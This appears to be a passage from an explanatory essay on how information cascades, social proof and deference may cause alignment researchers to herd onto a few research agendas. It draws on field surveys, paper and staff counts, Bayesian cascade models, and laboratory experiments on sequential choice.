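# How information cascades, social proof and deference can cause herding in alignment research

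## Research agendas in alignment and how people choose among them

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their designers and users intend, including future systems more capable than today's. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. Researchers pursue many agendas, which are lines of work with shared aims and methods, and they disagree about which of these will turn out to matter. Because an agenda's promise is hard to judge from its results so far, researchers also look at what their colleagues have chosen. They may learn something from those choices, but they may also end up herding, which means gathering on one agenda because others are already there, whatever its merit.

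### Five agendas

The consultancy Arb Research surveys the field every year, and for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* its team sorted the year's public work into about 70 agendas. According to the review's *Methodology*, an agenda may hang together through similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some have a clear centre, such as the work at the AI company Anthropic on circuits inside neural networks. Others have grown large without any leader. Five broad agendas take in much of the work:

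- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features.
- People who work on alignment training adjust a model so that its outputs come closer to what people want.
- Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise a system on tasks that people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models debate before a judge.
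- Evaluation researchers build tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do.
- Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study agency, optimisation and trust, with much more capable systems in mind.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the field differently, largely by the stages of building a system, with risk assessment first and then specification, design and verification. How crowded an agenda looks depends partly on how the field is divided.

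### Why promise is hard to judge

Many of the systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so the case for an agenda rests on assumptions about them. Arb Research uses the term "iterative alignment" for the everyday work of tuning models through their outputs. It lists the assumptions behind this work, including that capabilities grow smoothly, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, runs a theory track based on nearly the opposite assumption, that scaling up current empirical techniques will not settle some of the hardest questions. Both camps can expect good results on present models, so such results are weak evidence for either position over the other.

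Feedback is also slow, and many researchers never get any. Necula (2026) points out in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research* that researchers outside the AI companies seldom learn how their methods perform on the companies' models, so they choose agendas based on their general views of what safety research should be. Necula is a newcomer writing from experience and offers no survey, but the gap is easy to see, since an outsider can publish a method for detecting deception and never find out whether it works on the models that people most want to check.

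Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. One possible measure is spec compliance, the degree to which a model follows its developer's written rules. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists it among several measures on which more capable models are also better aligned, though the improvement falls short of what the higher stakes demand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress empirically. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, much of the feedback in this approach comes from proxy tasks. Someone must therefore still judge whether the proxy resembles the real problem. The MATS theory track aims instead at durable conceptual progress,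 which no experiment on a current model would detect. The neighbouring field of risk management has the same problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the pace of technological change.

### Where the papers and the people are

The best count of AI safety papers comes from a 2026 classification of all papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract and marked 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3% between 2019 and 2026.

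A separate headcount from September 2025 gives about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at 68 active technical safety organisations, roughly double an estimate of 300 for 2022. Its compiler assigned each organisation to a single category. The table compares the two counts where their categories roughly match.

| Subdomain | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers | Staff at organisations in that category, 2025 |
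|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 122 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | no separate category |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | no separate category |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | no separate category |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | no separate category |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | no separate category |
| Evaluations (papers: dangerous capabilities only) | 55 | 2.4% | 100 |
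| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 8 |
| Control (containing models that may be misaligned) | 9 | 0.4% | 11 |
| Eight smaller subdomains together | 176 | 7.6% | no matching total |

Evaluations account for 2.4% of the papers but about 16% of the staff. Much of the difference probably comes from where people publish. Conference data omit preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, and much safety work appears only there. The website of Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 69 papers under just five kinds of evaluation, nearly all from a single year, compared with 55 dangerous-capability papers at the conferences since 2019. Classifying papers is also difficult because the border between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness or explainable AI is fuzzy, and a title and abstract do not always show which side a paper falls on.

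Most of the conference authors also work outside safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the compilers found such a link for 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve. They missed some links, but most of the growth clearly comes from machine-learning researchers outside the dedicated safety field. These researchers have their own colleagues to watch and may never have compared interpretability with agent foundations.

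The headcount also has problems. It lists all 40 Anthropic staff under interpretability, although Arb Research names thirteen safety teams at the company, and it lists 15 people at OpenAI. A newer count by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, is far higher. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's total as roughly 373 safety staff at four companies, about 200 of them at OpenAI, but adds that the total lacks a clear definition of safety work. Arb Research puts more than 500 people on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams that tune models for release. These figures don't support a ranking of agendas by staff. The ranking by papers is more reliable for the kind of work that becomes a conference paper.

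On that ranking, interpretability and alignment training make up 48% of the total. That concentration alone does not show herding. Many people may have examined the evidence independently and found the same agendas the most promising. Some agendas also produce experiments that fit a conference paper, while others produce long arguments that reviewers at a machine-learning venue would struggle to evaluate. Adversarial robustness, the study of how models hold up against inputs designed to fool them, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Researchers could have made that shift because they had learned something new or because they were following a fashion.

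### A newcomer's choice

A software engineer who wants to move into alignment research will probably begin with a short introductory course and some overview posts, then work through the material of ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks whose curriculum is free online. ARENA teaches the basics of deep learning, the architecture of language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Many mentors expect applicants to know this material. The engineer may therefore spend weeks learning the skills of one agenda before comparing it with any other.

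Among the fellowships, SPAR, a part-time online programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, tagged by research area. Full-time programmes are harder to enter. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) gives acceptance rates of around 3–10% for selective programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. At MATS, candidates fill in a general form and then, as MATS told applicants for an earlier cohort, apply to a particular mentor, who reviews the application independently. Candidates should read the mentor's agenda before applying. Those who get in develop their research direction with the mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page. Most applicants therefore choose an agenda by choosing a mentor, and the mentors come from a fairly small circle. For its autumn cohort, MATS (2026) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the research group Redwood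 among their employers.

The supply of mentors can therefore concentrate newcomers in a few agendas even if none of them copies another. MATS noticed this in its own programme and said, in a review of its winter 2023–24 cohort, that it would shift its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Such programmes train many people relative to the size of the field. According to one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research fellowships that year, several times the 620 staff in the 2025 headcount.

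In an online fellowship, the engineer can mostly ask the mentor and the other members of the team. In a residential one, the engineer can also ask the other fellows and whoever works in the building. These people have already chosen an agenda, and the engineer sees their choices far more clearly than their reasons. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, calls the projects "more like a bet than a menu" and describes months of reading mentor pages and making "an educated guess" about the thinking behind the projects.

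The public record of alignment agendas is incomplete. Arb Research listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda in 2025 as "None" and offered one researcher's personal views as a substitute. Its reviewers aimed to cover papers and blog posts, but not the private documents and chat servers where researchers also argue, and they concede in the *Methodology* that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". When they searched for published criticism of each agenda, they found technical critiques "somewhat rare". An engineer who reads everything available will therefore find plenty of finished work but few of the objections to it.

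### What herding means

Herding is people making the same choice because others made it, whatever their reason for following. If ten researchers each study the same strong experimental result and move to interpretability because of it, none of them has herded, since each would have moved even if the other nine had not. But if one researcher studies the result and moves, and nine others move because the first one did, those nine have herded, even if all ten should be working on interpretability. Any harm comes from losing the nine assessments they would have made themselves, some of which might have reached a different conclusion.

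People can come to follow one another in several ways:

- A researcher may infer from colleagues' choices that they know something, and copy them; when this reasoning leads each person in turn to follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence, the result is an information cascade.
- Votes, citation counts and crowded workshops can serve as evidence of quality, which psychologists call social proof.
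- Through deference, a researcher adopts a prominent colleague's conclusion because the colleague holds it, without judging the reasons.
- Someone who doubts the majority may follow it anyway to protect a reputation, since an error shared with many colleagues costs less than an error made alone.
- When people keep their doubts to themselves, each of them can overestimate how convinced the others are.
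- In a densely connected community, everyone hears the same early results at once, and a misleading one can turn the whole group away from a good agenda before anybody has tested it properly.

### How much evidence should move a belief

Several of these mechanisms depend on how far a piece of evidence, or another person's choice, ought to shift an opinion. Bayes' rule gives the amount, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 3 that an agenda is promising mean one chance in favour for every three against, a probability of 25%. The rule is:

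posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the agenda is promising, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agenda is not.

Suppose the engineer starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the agenda is promising and runs a small pilot experiment. A promising agenda would give a good result 70% of the time, and an unpromising one 30% of the time. The result is the engineer's private signal, meaning evidence that others cannot see. The signal's precision, written p, is the chance that it is correct, which here is 70%. If the pilot goes well, the likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p) = 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and the posterior odds are 1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, which is a probability of 7/16, or about 44%. The engineer is more hopeful than before but still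 thinks the agenda is probably unpromising. If the pilot goes badly, the likelihood ratio is 3/7, the posterior odds are 1/7 and the probability is 12.5%.

Now a colleague runs a separate pilot of the same precision, and it also goes well. The odds become 7/9 × 7/3 = 49/27, a probability of about 64%, and the engineer has good reason to join. The multiplication is valid only because the two pilots are independent, meaning that once the true worth of the agenda is fixed, the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the colleague had only heard about the engineer's pilot and passed the news back, the report would have been equally likely whether or not the agenda was promising, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 44%. The same is true if the colleague joins the agenda without running a pilot, because a job happened to be open there. An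 engineer who mistakes that choice for a second good result will estimate 64% when the evidence supports only 44%.

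## How rational copying produces an information cascade

The engineer who treats a colleague's new job as a second experiment is reasoning incorrectly, but people can also herd without making any mistake. Two papers showed this independently in 1992. Both describe people who choose one after another, see what earlier people chose but not why, and apply Bayes' rule correctly to everything they see. After a certain point, each person does best to copy, even when their private evidence points the other way. People who choose later then can't find out what that evidence was.

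### A hundred diners and two restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially believes there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each of 100 diners also has a private signal, such as a friend's tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner sees this and infers that the first diner's tip favoured A. Her own tip favours B, so the two tips cancel out, and she chooses A because it was slightly more likely to be better to begin with. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, as does everyone after. All 100 diners go to A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that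 B is better.

If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B because of his own tip, and everyone else would have followed. Copying was sensible for her, but it left the 98 people after her worse off, an effect Banerjee calls a "herd externality".

In Banerjee's full model there are infinitely many options, laid out along a line, and only one of them pays anything. Each person has a lead with probability α, and a lead is correct with probability β. People without a lead copy someone who seems to have one, and once two people stand at the same spot, others usually join them. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is

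(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

In Banerjee's model of herding, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. If half of them have a lead and one lead in five is correct, the chance that nobody in a large population chooses correctly is two thirds. If the same people chose without watching each other, a large enough population would almost certainly include someone who chose correctly. Banerjee lists academics who pick a "hot" topic among the cases the model might describe. An extra reward for being first to the right answer, as in academic life, reduces the herding, but only a very large one would end it.

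### Two agendas and a queue of researchers

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, work with just two options, which makes every step easy to follow. In terms of research agendas, the set-up is this:

- Exactly one of two agendas, A and B, is sound, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the sound one.
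- Researchers choose in a fixed order, and each sees all earlier choices but none of the reasons for them.
- Each researcher has a private signal that points to the sound agenda with probability p. Given the truth, the signals are independent.
- Picking the sound agenda is worth the same to everyone, however many others are on it, and nobody can split their time between the two.
- A researcher who finds the odds exactly even tosses a coin.

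If p is 0.6, a signal for A multiplies the odds for A by 0.6/0.4, or 3/2, and a signal for B multiplies them by 2/3.

Maya chooses first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and anyone who sees her choice can tell what her signal was. Suppose she picks A.

Noor comes next. If her signal also favours A, the odds for A are 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4, and she picks A. If it favours B, the odds are 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, and she tosses a coin. An onlooker who sees Noor pick A therefore cannot be sure of her signal. It probably favoured A, but she may have received a signal for B and picked A on the coin toss.

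Omar has to account for the coin toss. If A is sound, Maya picks A with probability 0.6. Noor then picks A with probability 0.8, which is 0.6 for a signal that favours A plus 0.2 for a contrary signal followed by a toss that favours A. The probability that both pick A is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If B is sound, it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The table gives the result for everything Omar might see.

| Choices by Maya and Noor | Probability if A is sound | Probability if B is sound | Odds for A |
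|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.48 | 0.28 | 12/7, about 1.7 to 1 |
| One each | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 to 1 |
| Both B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 7/12, about 0.6 to 1 |

If both picked A and Omar's signal favours B, his odds for A are 12/7 × 2/3 = 8/7, a probability of 53%, so he picks A despite his own evidence. He also picks A if his signal favours A. An information cascade starts with Omar because his choice is the same whichever signal he gets.

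Priya, who comes after Omar, sees three choices of A. She knows that Omar would have picked A whatever his signal was, so his choice has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the colleague's second-hand report in the earlier example. Her odds before looking at her own signal are therefore still 12/7, and she too picks A whatever her signal is. Everyone after her does the same, though none of them reasons badly or wants to conform.

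If Maya and Noor had chosen different agendas, the odds would have returned to 1 to 1, and Omar and Priya would have been in the positions Maya and Noor started in. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one agenda is two choices ahead. The same holds for any precision p between one half and 1. Two matching choices give odds of p(1 + p) to (1 − p)(2 − p) in favour of the chosen agenda. Because 1 + p is greater than 2 − p, these odds always outweigh the odds of p to (1 − p) from a single contrary signal.

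### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose that A is in fact sound, and call the chance of ending in a cascade on B w. After each pair of researchers one of three things has happened. With probability 0.28 a cascade on B has begun, with probability 0.48 a cascade on A has begun, and with probability 0.24 the pair has split and the process starts again. So

w = 0.28 + 0.24w

and w = 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. For any precision p the formula is

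w = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

On average, a cascade begins after fewer than three choices. The chance that ten researchers choose without starting one is below 0.1%, because that would take five split pairs in a row.

A researcher at p = 0.6 who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time. Watching the whole field reduces that only to 37%. If 101 researchers wrote down their signals without looking at each other's and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong about 2% of the time. A vote of three researchers would be wrong 35% of the time, which is still slightly better than the cascade.

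| Precision p | Error of one researcher alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Error of a majority among 101 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

Better signals help, but a cascade still wastes most of what the group knows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of work on these models, compares how much accuracy people gain by watching others' choices with how much they would gain by seeing all the earlier signals. Watching choices gives less than half of the possible gain however accurate the signals are, and about 8% of it when each signal is right 60% of the time.

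The outcome also depends heavily on who goes first. If the first four signals favour A, A, B and B, in that order, everyone settles on A, but if the same four signals arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone settles on B. The field would then have chosen one agenda over the other only because of the order in which the signals arrived.

The outcome can be worse if the first researcher is slightly better informed than the others. Suppose Maya's signal has a precision of 0.61 and everyone else's is 0.6. Noor copies Maya even if her own signal disagrees, because Maya's is still slightly more likely to be right. Everyone else does the same, so the entire field relies on one signal with a 39% chance of error. If Maya had been a little less reliable than the others, Noor would have used her own signal and later researchers would have had more information.

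Banerjee proposes keeping the early choosers from seeing one another's choices. If the first 21 researchers at p = 0.6 chose this way and the rest could then see the tally, the error rate among those who came next would fall to about 17%. The early choosers would lose little accuracy, because at this precision watching others improves it by only three percentage points.

### What twelve followers are worth

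An outsider who arrives late sees twelve researchers in a row on agenda A and nobody on B. If the twelve had chosen independently, the odds for A would be (3/2)^12, or about 130 to 1, a probability above 99%. If they chose in sequence and watched each other, the odds are 12/7, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The last ten choices add no information, and neither would a thousand more made the same way.

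The outsider cannot tell these two histories apart by counting how many people chose each option, because the difference lies in what each person could see before choosing, and a list of who works on what seldom records that. Published reasons would help more. In the survey's comparison case, each person can see the earlier signals as well as the earlier choices. Contrary evidence then keeps accumulating even while everybody still picks A, and given enough people the group almost surely ends on the right option. A researcher who joins the popular agenda can therefore still help later arrivals by publishing a pilot result that counted against it.

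### Why one finding can reverse a long cascade

Cascades in the model don't get harder to stop as they grow, unlike bandwagons sustained by punishment or the benefits of fitting in, because the evidence behind them stops growing almost at once. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this property fragility. The survey defines a cascade as fragile if a public signal no better than one person's private signal could break it, so that the next person's choice depends on their own evidence again.

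Suppose the twelve researchers are on A, with odds of 12/7, and someone publishes a result that favours B and has the same precision as a private signal, 0.6. The odds for A fall to 8/7. If the next researcher's own signal favours B, her odds for A are 8/7 × 2/3 = 16/21 and she picks B. If her signal favours A, she stays with A. Because her choice depends on her signal, it is the first informative choice since Noor's. If she and the researcher after her both pick B, a new cascade starts on B. This one weak result moves the field to B 47% of the time if B is the sound agenda, and 21% of the time if A is.

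A weaker finding can also break the cascade. If its precision is above about 0.53, the next researcher will consult her own signal. A finding with a precision of 0.75 moves everybody to B at once, because the odds for A drop to 4/7 and even a researcher whose private signal favours A does better to pick B. Such a finding carries less weight than three private signals. If twelve researchers had chosen A independently, it would have had almost no effect, since the odds for A would still have been about 43 to 1.

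This makes wrong cascades easier to repair than you might expect from the 37%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the correct cascade is under way when the thousandth person chooses, at a precision of 0.75. It is under way 81% of the time with no public findings, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

Once a cascade has begun, any public finding helps those who have yet to choose, because without it they would learn nothing new. But a weak finding published before anyone has chosen can do harm. At a precision of 0.61, it would outweigh every private signal, everyone would follow it, and the field would again rest on one piece of evidence. Suspicion that circumstances have changed can also overturn a cascade. In one example from the 1992 paper, the right answer has a 5% chance of switching after the hundredth person. The chance that behaviour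 switches is over 9%, because people who suspect a change return to their own signals and may settle on a different choice by chance.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use tonsillectomy as a real example. For decades, doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some regions of England had half the national rate of the operation and others had three times the national rate, and the only difference anyone could find was in local medical opinion. The operation later fell out of favour. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that scientific theories can spread in the same way, because few people, even among physicists, can carefully examine the evidence on every major theory, so people have to rely on what others have decided. These cases fit the model, but they don't prove that it is the right explanation. Doctors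 may also have feared blame for departing from local custom, and Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that most real cases involve several such causes.

### What happens in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows every participant's private signal and can see exactly when someone goes against it. The standard design comes from Anderson and Holt (1997). One urn holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and another holds two marked b and one marked a. The experimenter picks an urn at random, and six participants guess in turn which one it is. Before guessing, each participant privately sees one ball drawn from the urn, which indicates the correct urn two times in three, and hears all the earlier guesses. A correct guess earns $2.

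Cascades did form, with participants ignoring their private draw and joining the others in about 70% of the cases where a perfect reasoner would have done so. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) recomputed the figures by length of run and found that 64% followed after two identical guesses and 80% after five. Under the model, the two rates should be equal, since the third, fourth and fifth guesses add no evidence. Participants strayed further from the theory when Anderson and Holt used urns in which a b ball was much stronger evidence than an a ball, so that counting guesses no longer gave the right answer.

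Others doubted that Bayesian reasoning explained much of this behavior. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better. Kübler and Weizsäcker charged participants a small fee for a private draw. In theory, only the first person should buy one and the rest should copy, but participants bought far more draws than that.

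Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 such experiments. To account for mistakes by earlier participants, Weizsäcker used the actual results to estimate how often a person's own signal was wrong in each situation, given everything that person could see. A payoff-maximising player would go against their own signal once the odds that it was wrong passed 1 to 1, but the average player did so only once the odds passed 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players failed to do it. They earned only 53% of the available payoff in those situations, little more than they would have earned by guessing at random, according to an earlier version of the paper (Weizsäcker, 2008, *Do we follow others when we should?*).

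The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a reply under the same title, object that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that occurred, although participants knew the true figure. Using the true values and mostly the same data (30,683 decisions by 2,948 people), they found that players made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, against 44% in the original, and earned 87% of what they could have. The tipping point fell from a 68% chance that the private signal was wrong to 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. They also cite one large experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People seem to lean towards their own evidence when a crowd is small, by an amount that varies with the experiment and is probably less than Weizsäcker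 first reported.

A small reluctance to copy has a large effect on later researchers. Suppose that researchers with signals of precision 0.6 go against their own evidence only when the odds against it exceed 2 to 1, and that they all know this about one another. After Maya and Noor have picked A, Omar's contrary signal leaves the odds at only 1.5 to 1 in favor of A, so he picks B and everyone learns what his signal was. A cascade now begins only when one agenda is three choices ahead. That takes about eight researchers on average, and the cascade is wrong 23% of the time, down from 37%. The lower threshold of 1.6 to 1 gives the same result. Each researcher who resists copying accepts a slightly lower chance of being right, and those who choose later benefit. The 2021 survey makes a similar point about overconfident people, who trust their own signals too much but can improve the choices of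 everyone after them.

Weizsäcker's finding doesn't refute the mechanism, but it weakens its most dramatic prediction, that a field will lock in after two or three choices. Other laboratory evidence suggests that cascades are harder to break than the theory predicts. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues had one group guess in sequence with signals that were right two times in three, while better-informed participants watched, each with a signal that was right four times in five. A signal that good should outweigh any cascade in the other group, so a better-informed participant with contrary evidence should always break away. Only a third did, and the share fell to 15% after five or more identical guesses. Participants also reported growing more confident as the run lengthened, as though each new guess added evidence. Anderson and Holt had seen signs of the same resistance when they added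 public draws partway through a round. The cascade collapsed in only 5 of the 13 cases where a participant's draws contradicted it.

People therefore seem to give a short run of choices too little weight and a long run too much. A researcher who arrives late with good evidence against a popular agenda is then likely to keep quiet or join in, although the theory predicts they would change everyone's mind. Longer experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Goeree and colleagues (2007) ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses, and most cascades broke because somebody with a contrary signal followed it. When a wrong cascade broke, the one that replaced it was usually right. But when signals were right two times in three, runs that reached a dozen identical guesses broke less than 10% of the time.

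## Which conditions of the cascade model hold for agenda choice

In a laboratory test of the cascade model, the experimenter sets the order of guesses and what each person can see, and a correct guess pays the same however many others made it. Nobody sets these conditions when researchers choose agendas. Economists have worked out what happens when each of the model's few premises fails. Some failures make a lasting error much less likely, and others make it worse.

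### Choosing in turn

Maya, Noor and Omar chose one at a time, but alignment fellows arrive in cohorts whose members apply within the same few weeks, mostly without knowing what the others will pick. This makes a wrong cascade less likely, for the same reason as Banerjee's proposal to hide early choices. If researchers with signals of precision 0.6 arrive in groups of ten, and each group sees only the choices of earlier groups, the cascade is wrong 21% of the time instead of 37%. However, the improvement comes from people who choose before there is anything to copy, and nobody entering the field today can do that.

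People can also wait before choosing. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Zhang in which people differ in how good their evidence is, and each knows only the quality of their own. Whoever has the best evidence gains least from waiting and moves first. Everyone else then follows at once, so a long lull ends in a sudden rush and the whole group relies on one person's evidence.

Researchers also choose more than once, unlike the people in the cascade model. A researcher who can change agendas and gets new evidence each year has many chances to correct a mistake. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2024) studied rational people in a network who choose repeatedly. Their chance of choosing correctly approaches certainty, but the speed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size or shape. Being able to switch therefore makes a permanent error unlikely in alignment, but it doesn't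 mean that a larger field will find its errors sooner.

### Few options or many

In the model, each person chooses one of two agendas and cannot divide their time between them. *On the convergence of informational cascades* (Lee, 1993) showed that wrong cascades can occur when the options are separate like this. If people instead choose from a continuous range, and any small change in belief shifts their choice a little, each choice reveals the evidence behind it and the group converges on the truth.

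The 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's review don't bring the field much closer to avoiding cascades, because they are still separate jobs. Finer gradation would help, such as researchers putting 60% of their time into A when they are 60% sure of it, but the steps have to be quite small. Bikhchandani and colleagues analyse a version in which people try to match their choice to the truth and incur a penalty equal to the square of the error. If signals are right 60% of the time, Maya expects a penalty of 0.4 if she commits fully to the agenda her signal favours and 0.25 if she splits her time equally. She therefore splits it whatever her signal is, Noor learns nothing from her, and everyone after them does the same. The group ends up worse informed than if splitting had not been an option. Steps of a quarter would not help either, since 0.6 is closer to a half than to three quarters. With steps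 of a tenth, Maya would put either 60% or 40% of her time into A, and Noor could infer her signal from that. When signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 evenly spaced options leave everybody at or near the middle.

Individual researchers usually have to accept or decline a fellowship place or a job as a whole, so they fit the model's premise of discrete choices fairly well. Funders don't, because they can divide a budget in any proportion. Observers could therefore learn more from a funder's portfolio than from a researcher's job, provided that the funder bases the proportions on its own evidence.

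### How strong the best evidence is

By itself, a signal of precision 0.6 can make a person at most 60% sure. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) examines what happens when some people might know much more. Signals are bounded if there is a limit, short of certainty, on how convinced one signal can make a person. They are unbounded if, for any confidence below 100% in either direction, there is some chance that a person receives evidence that strong. When there are two possible truths, a group is sure to learn the right one in the long run only if signals are unbounded.

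The limit on signal strength can make a wrong cascade permanent. Suppose a cascade on A is under way at odds of 12 to 7 in A's favour, although B is the sound agenda. One in every hundred new arrivals is now an expert whose signal has a precision of 0.95, and the others still have 0.6. An expert with evidence for B will choose B, and everyone later will follow, because they know that only an expert would have left A. About one arrival in 105 is an expert with the correct signal. Until one appears, each person who joins A makes it look slightly better, because an expert with evidence for B would have left. After about 266 such arrivals, the odds for A pass 19 to 1, and even an expert with contrary evidence will join A. About 8% of wrong cascades last that long, and nothing inside the model can then end them. If signals were unbounded, someone with strong enough evidence to leave A could always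 arrive.

Someone with decisive evidence might take a very long time to arrive. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a world in which such evidence is extremely rare from one in which it doesn't exist. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) shows that when more than two truths are possible, whether people learn depends on their preferences as well as their information, which matters for a field with dozens of agendas.

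The cascade model requires private signals to be weak, and in alignment they mostly are. A researcher could in principle find a proof that an approach must fail, or an experiment that settles the matter, but most have neither. Optimists and pessimists about current methods both expect good results on present models, so those results give a researcher little evidence about which side is right.

### Learning from results

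In the cascade model, researchers never find out how earlier choices turned out. Alignment researchers do get some results, though these arrive late and often come from proxy tasks. Such results are sometimes enough to expose a bad agenda, but they exist only for agendas that somebody has tried.

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with two options whose payoffs everyone sees as soon as one person has tried them. Option A yields either 1 or −1, and option B yields either 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the first person tries A and gets 1. B is worth 0 on average, so the next person will choose A unless they have good private evidence for B, and so will everyone after. Yet half the time B would have yielded 2. The first person to try B would get 1 less on average than from A, and each later person would gain 0.5 on average from knowing the result. The trial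 would therefore benefit the group if at least three people followed, but no individual has a reason to make it. In the same way, a field could stay with an agenda that steadily produces respectable papers, even if everyone judges those papers correctly.

Outsiders may also see a result without knowing what produced it. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, use the example of a parent who sees that few children are ill and cannot tell whether the disease is mild or most of the other children are vaccinated. Similarly, if an AI company's model behaves well but the company has not disclosed how it trained the model, outsiders cannot tell whether the method is sound or the problem was easy. Danenberg and Wolitzky find that people can still learn from such outcomes if private signals are very noisy, because everyone can then predict from the public record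 what the others did. When private signals are precise, people act on information that others cannot see, so their actions become hard to guess and learning can fail. Weak signals would therefore be an advantage in alignment research, but the result assumes that outcomes differ depending on which answer is true, and for the hardest alignment questions present-day outcomes may hardly differ.

### Crowding and company

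So far, a researcher's work on a sound agenda has been worth the same no matter how many people joined before them. But the first person to work on a problem can take the best questions, so suppose instead that work on a sound agenda is worth 1 if nobody else is on it, and 0.05 less for each person already there. Work on an unsound agenda is worth nothing, and signals again have a precision of 0.6.

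Maya picks A as before. If Noor's signal favours B, her odds are even, but she picks B instead of tossing a coin because no one else has chosen it. Her choice now always reveals her signal, so if she also picks A, the odds for A are 9/4. If Omar's signal then favours B, the odds for A fall to 3/2, a probability of 60%. Joining A is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to him and joining B is worth 0.4, so he follows the others and a cascade begins.

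This one doesn't last. Once seven people are on A, joining it is worth 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 to a researcher whose signal favours B, and she goes to B. A researcher whose signal favours A would still join A, so onlookers can again learn something from the choice. If the eighth person does pick A, the odds rise to 27/8 and copying resumes until twelve people are there, when another informative choice occurs. (Had Noor ignored crowding and tossed a coin, the evidence for A would have been weaker, and three people on A would have been enough to send a researcher with a contrary signal to B.)

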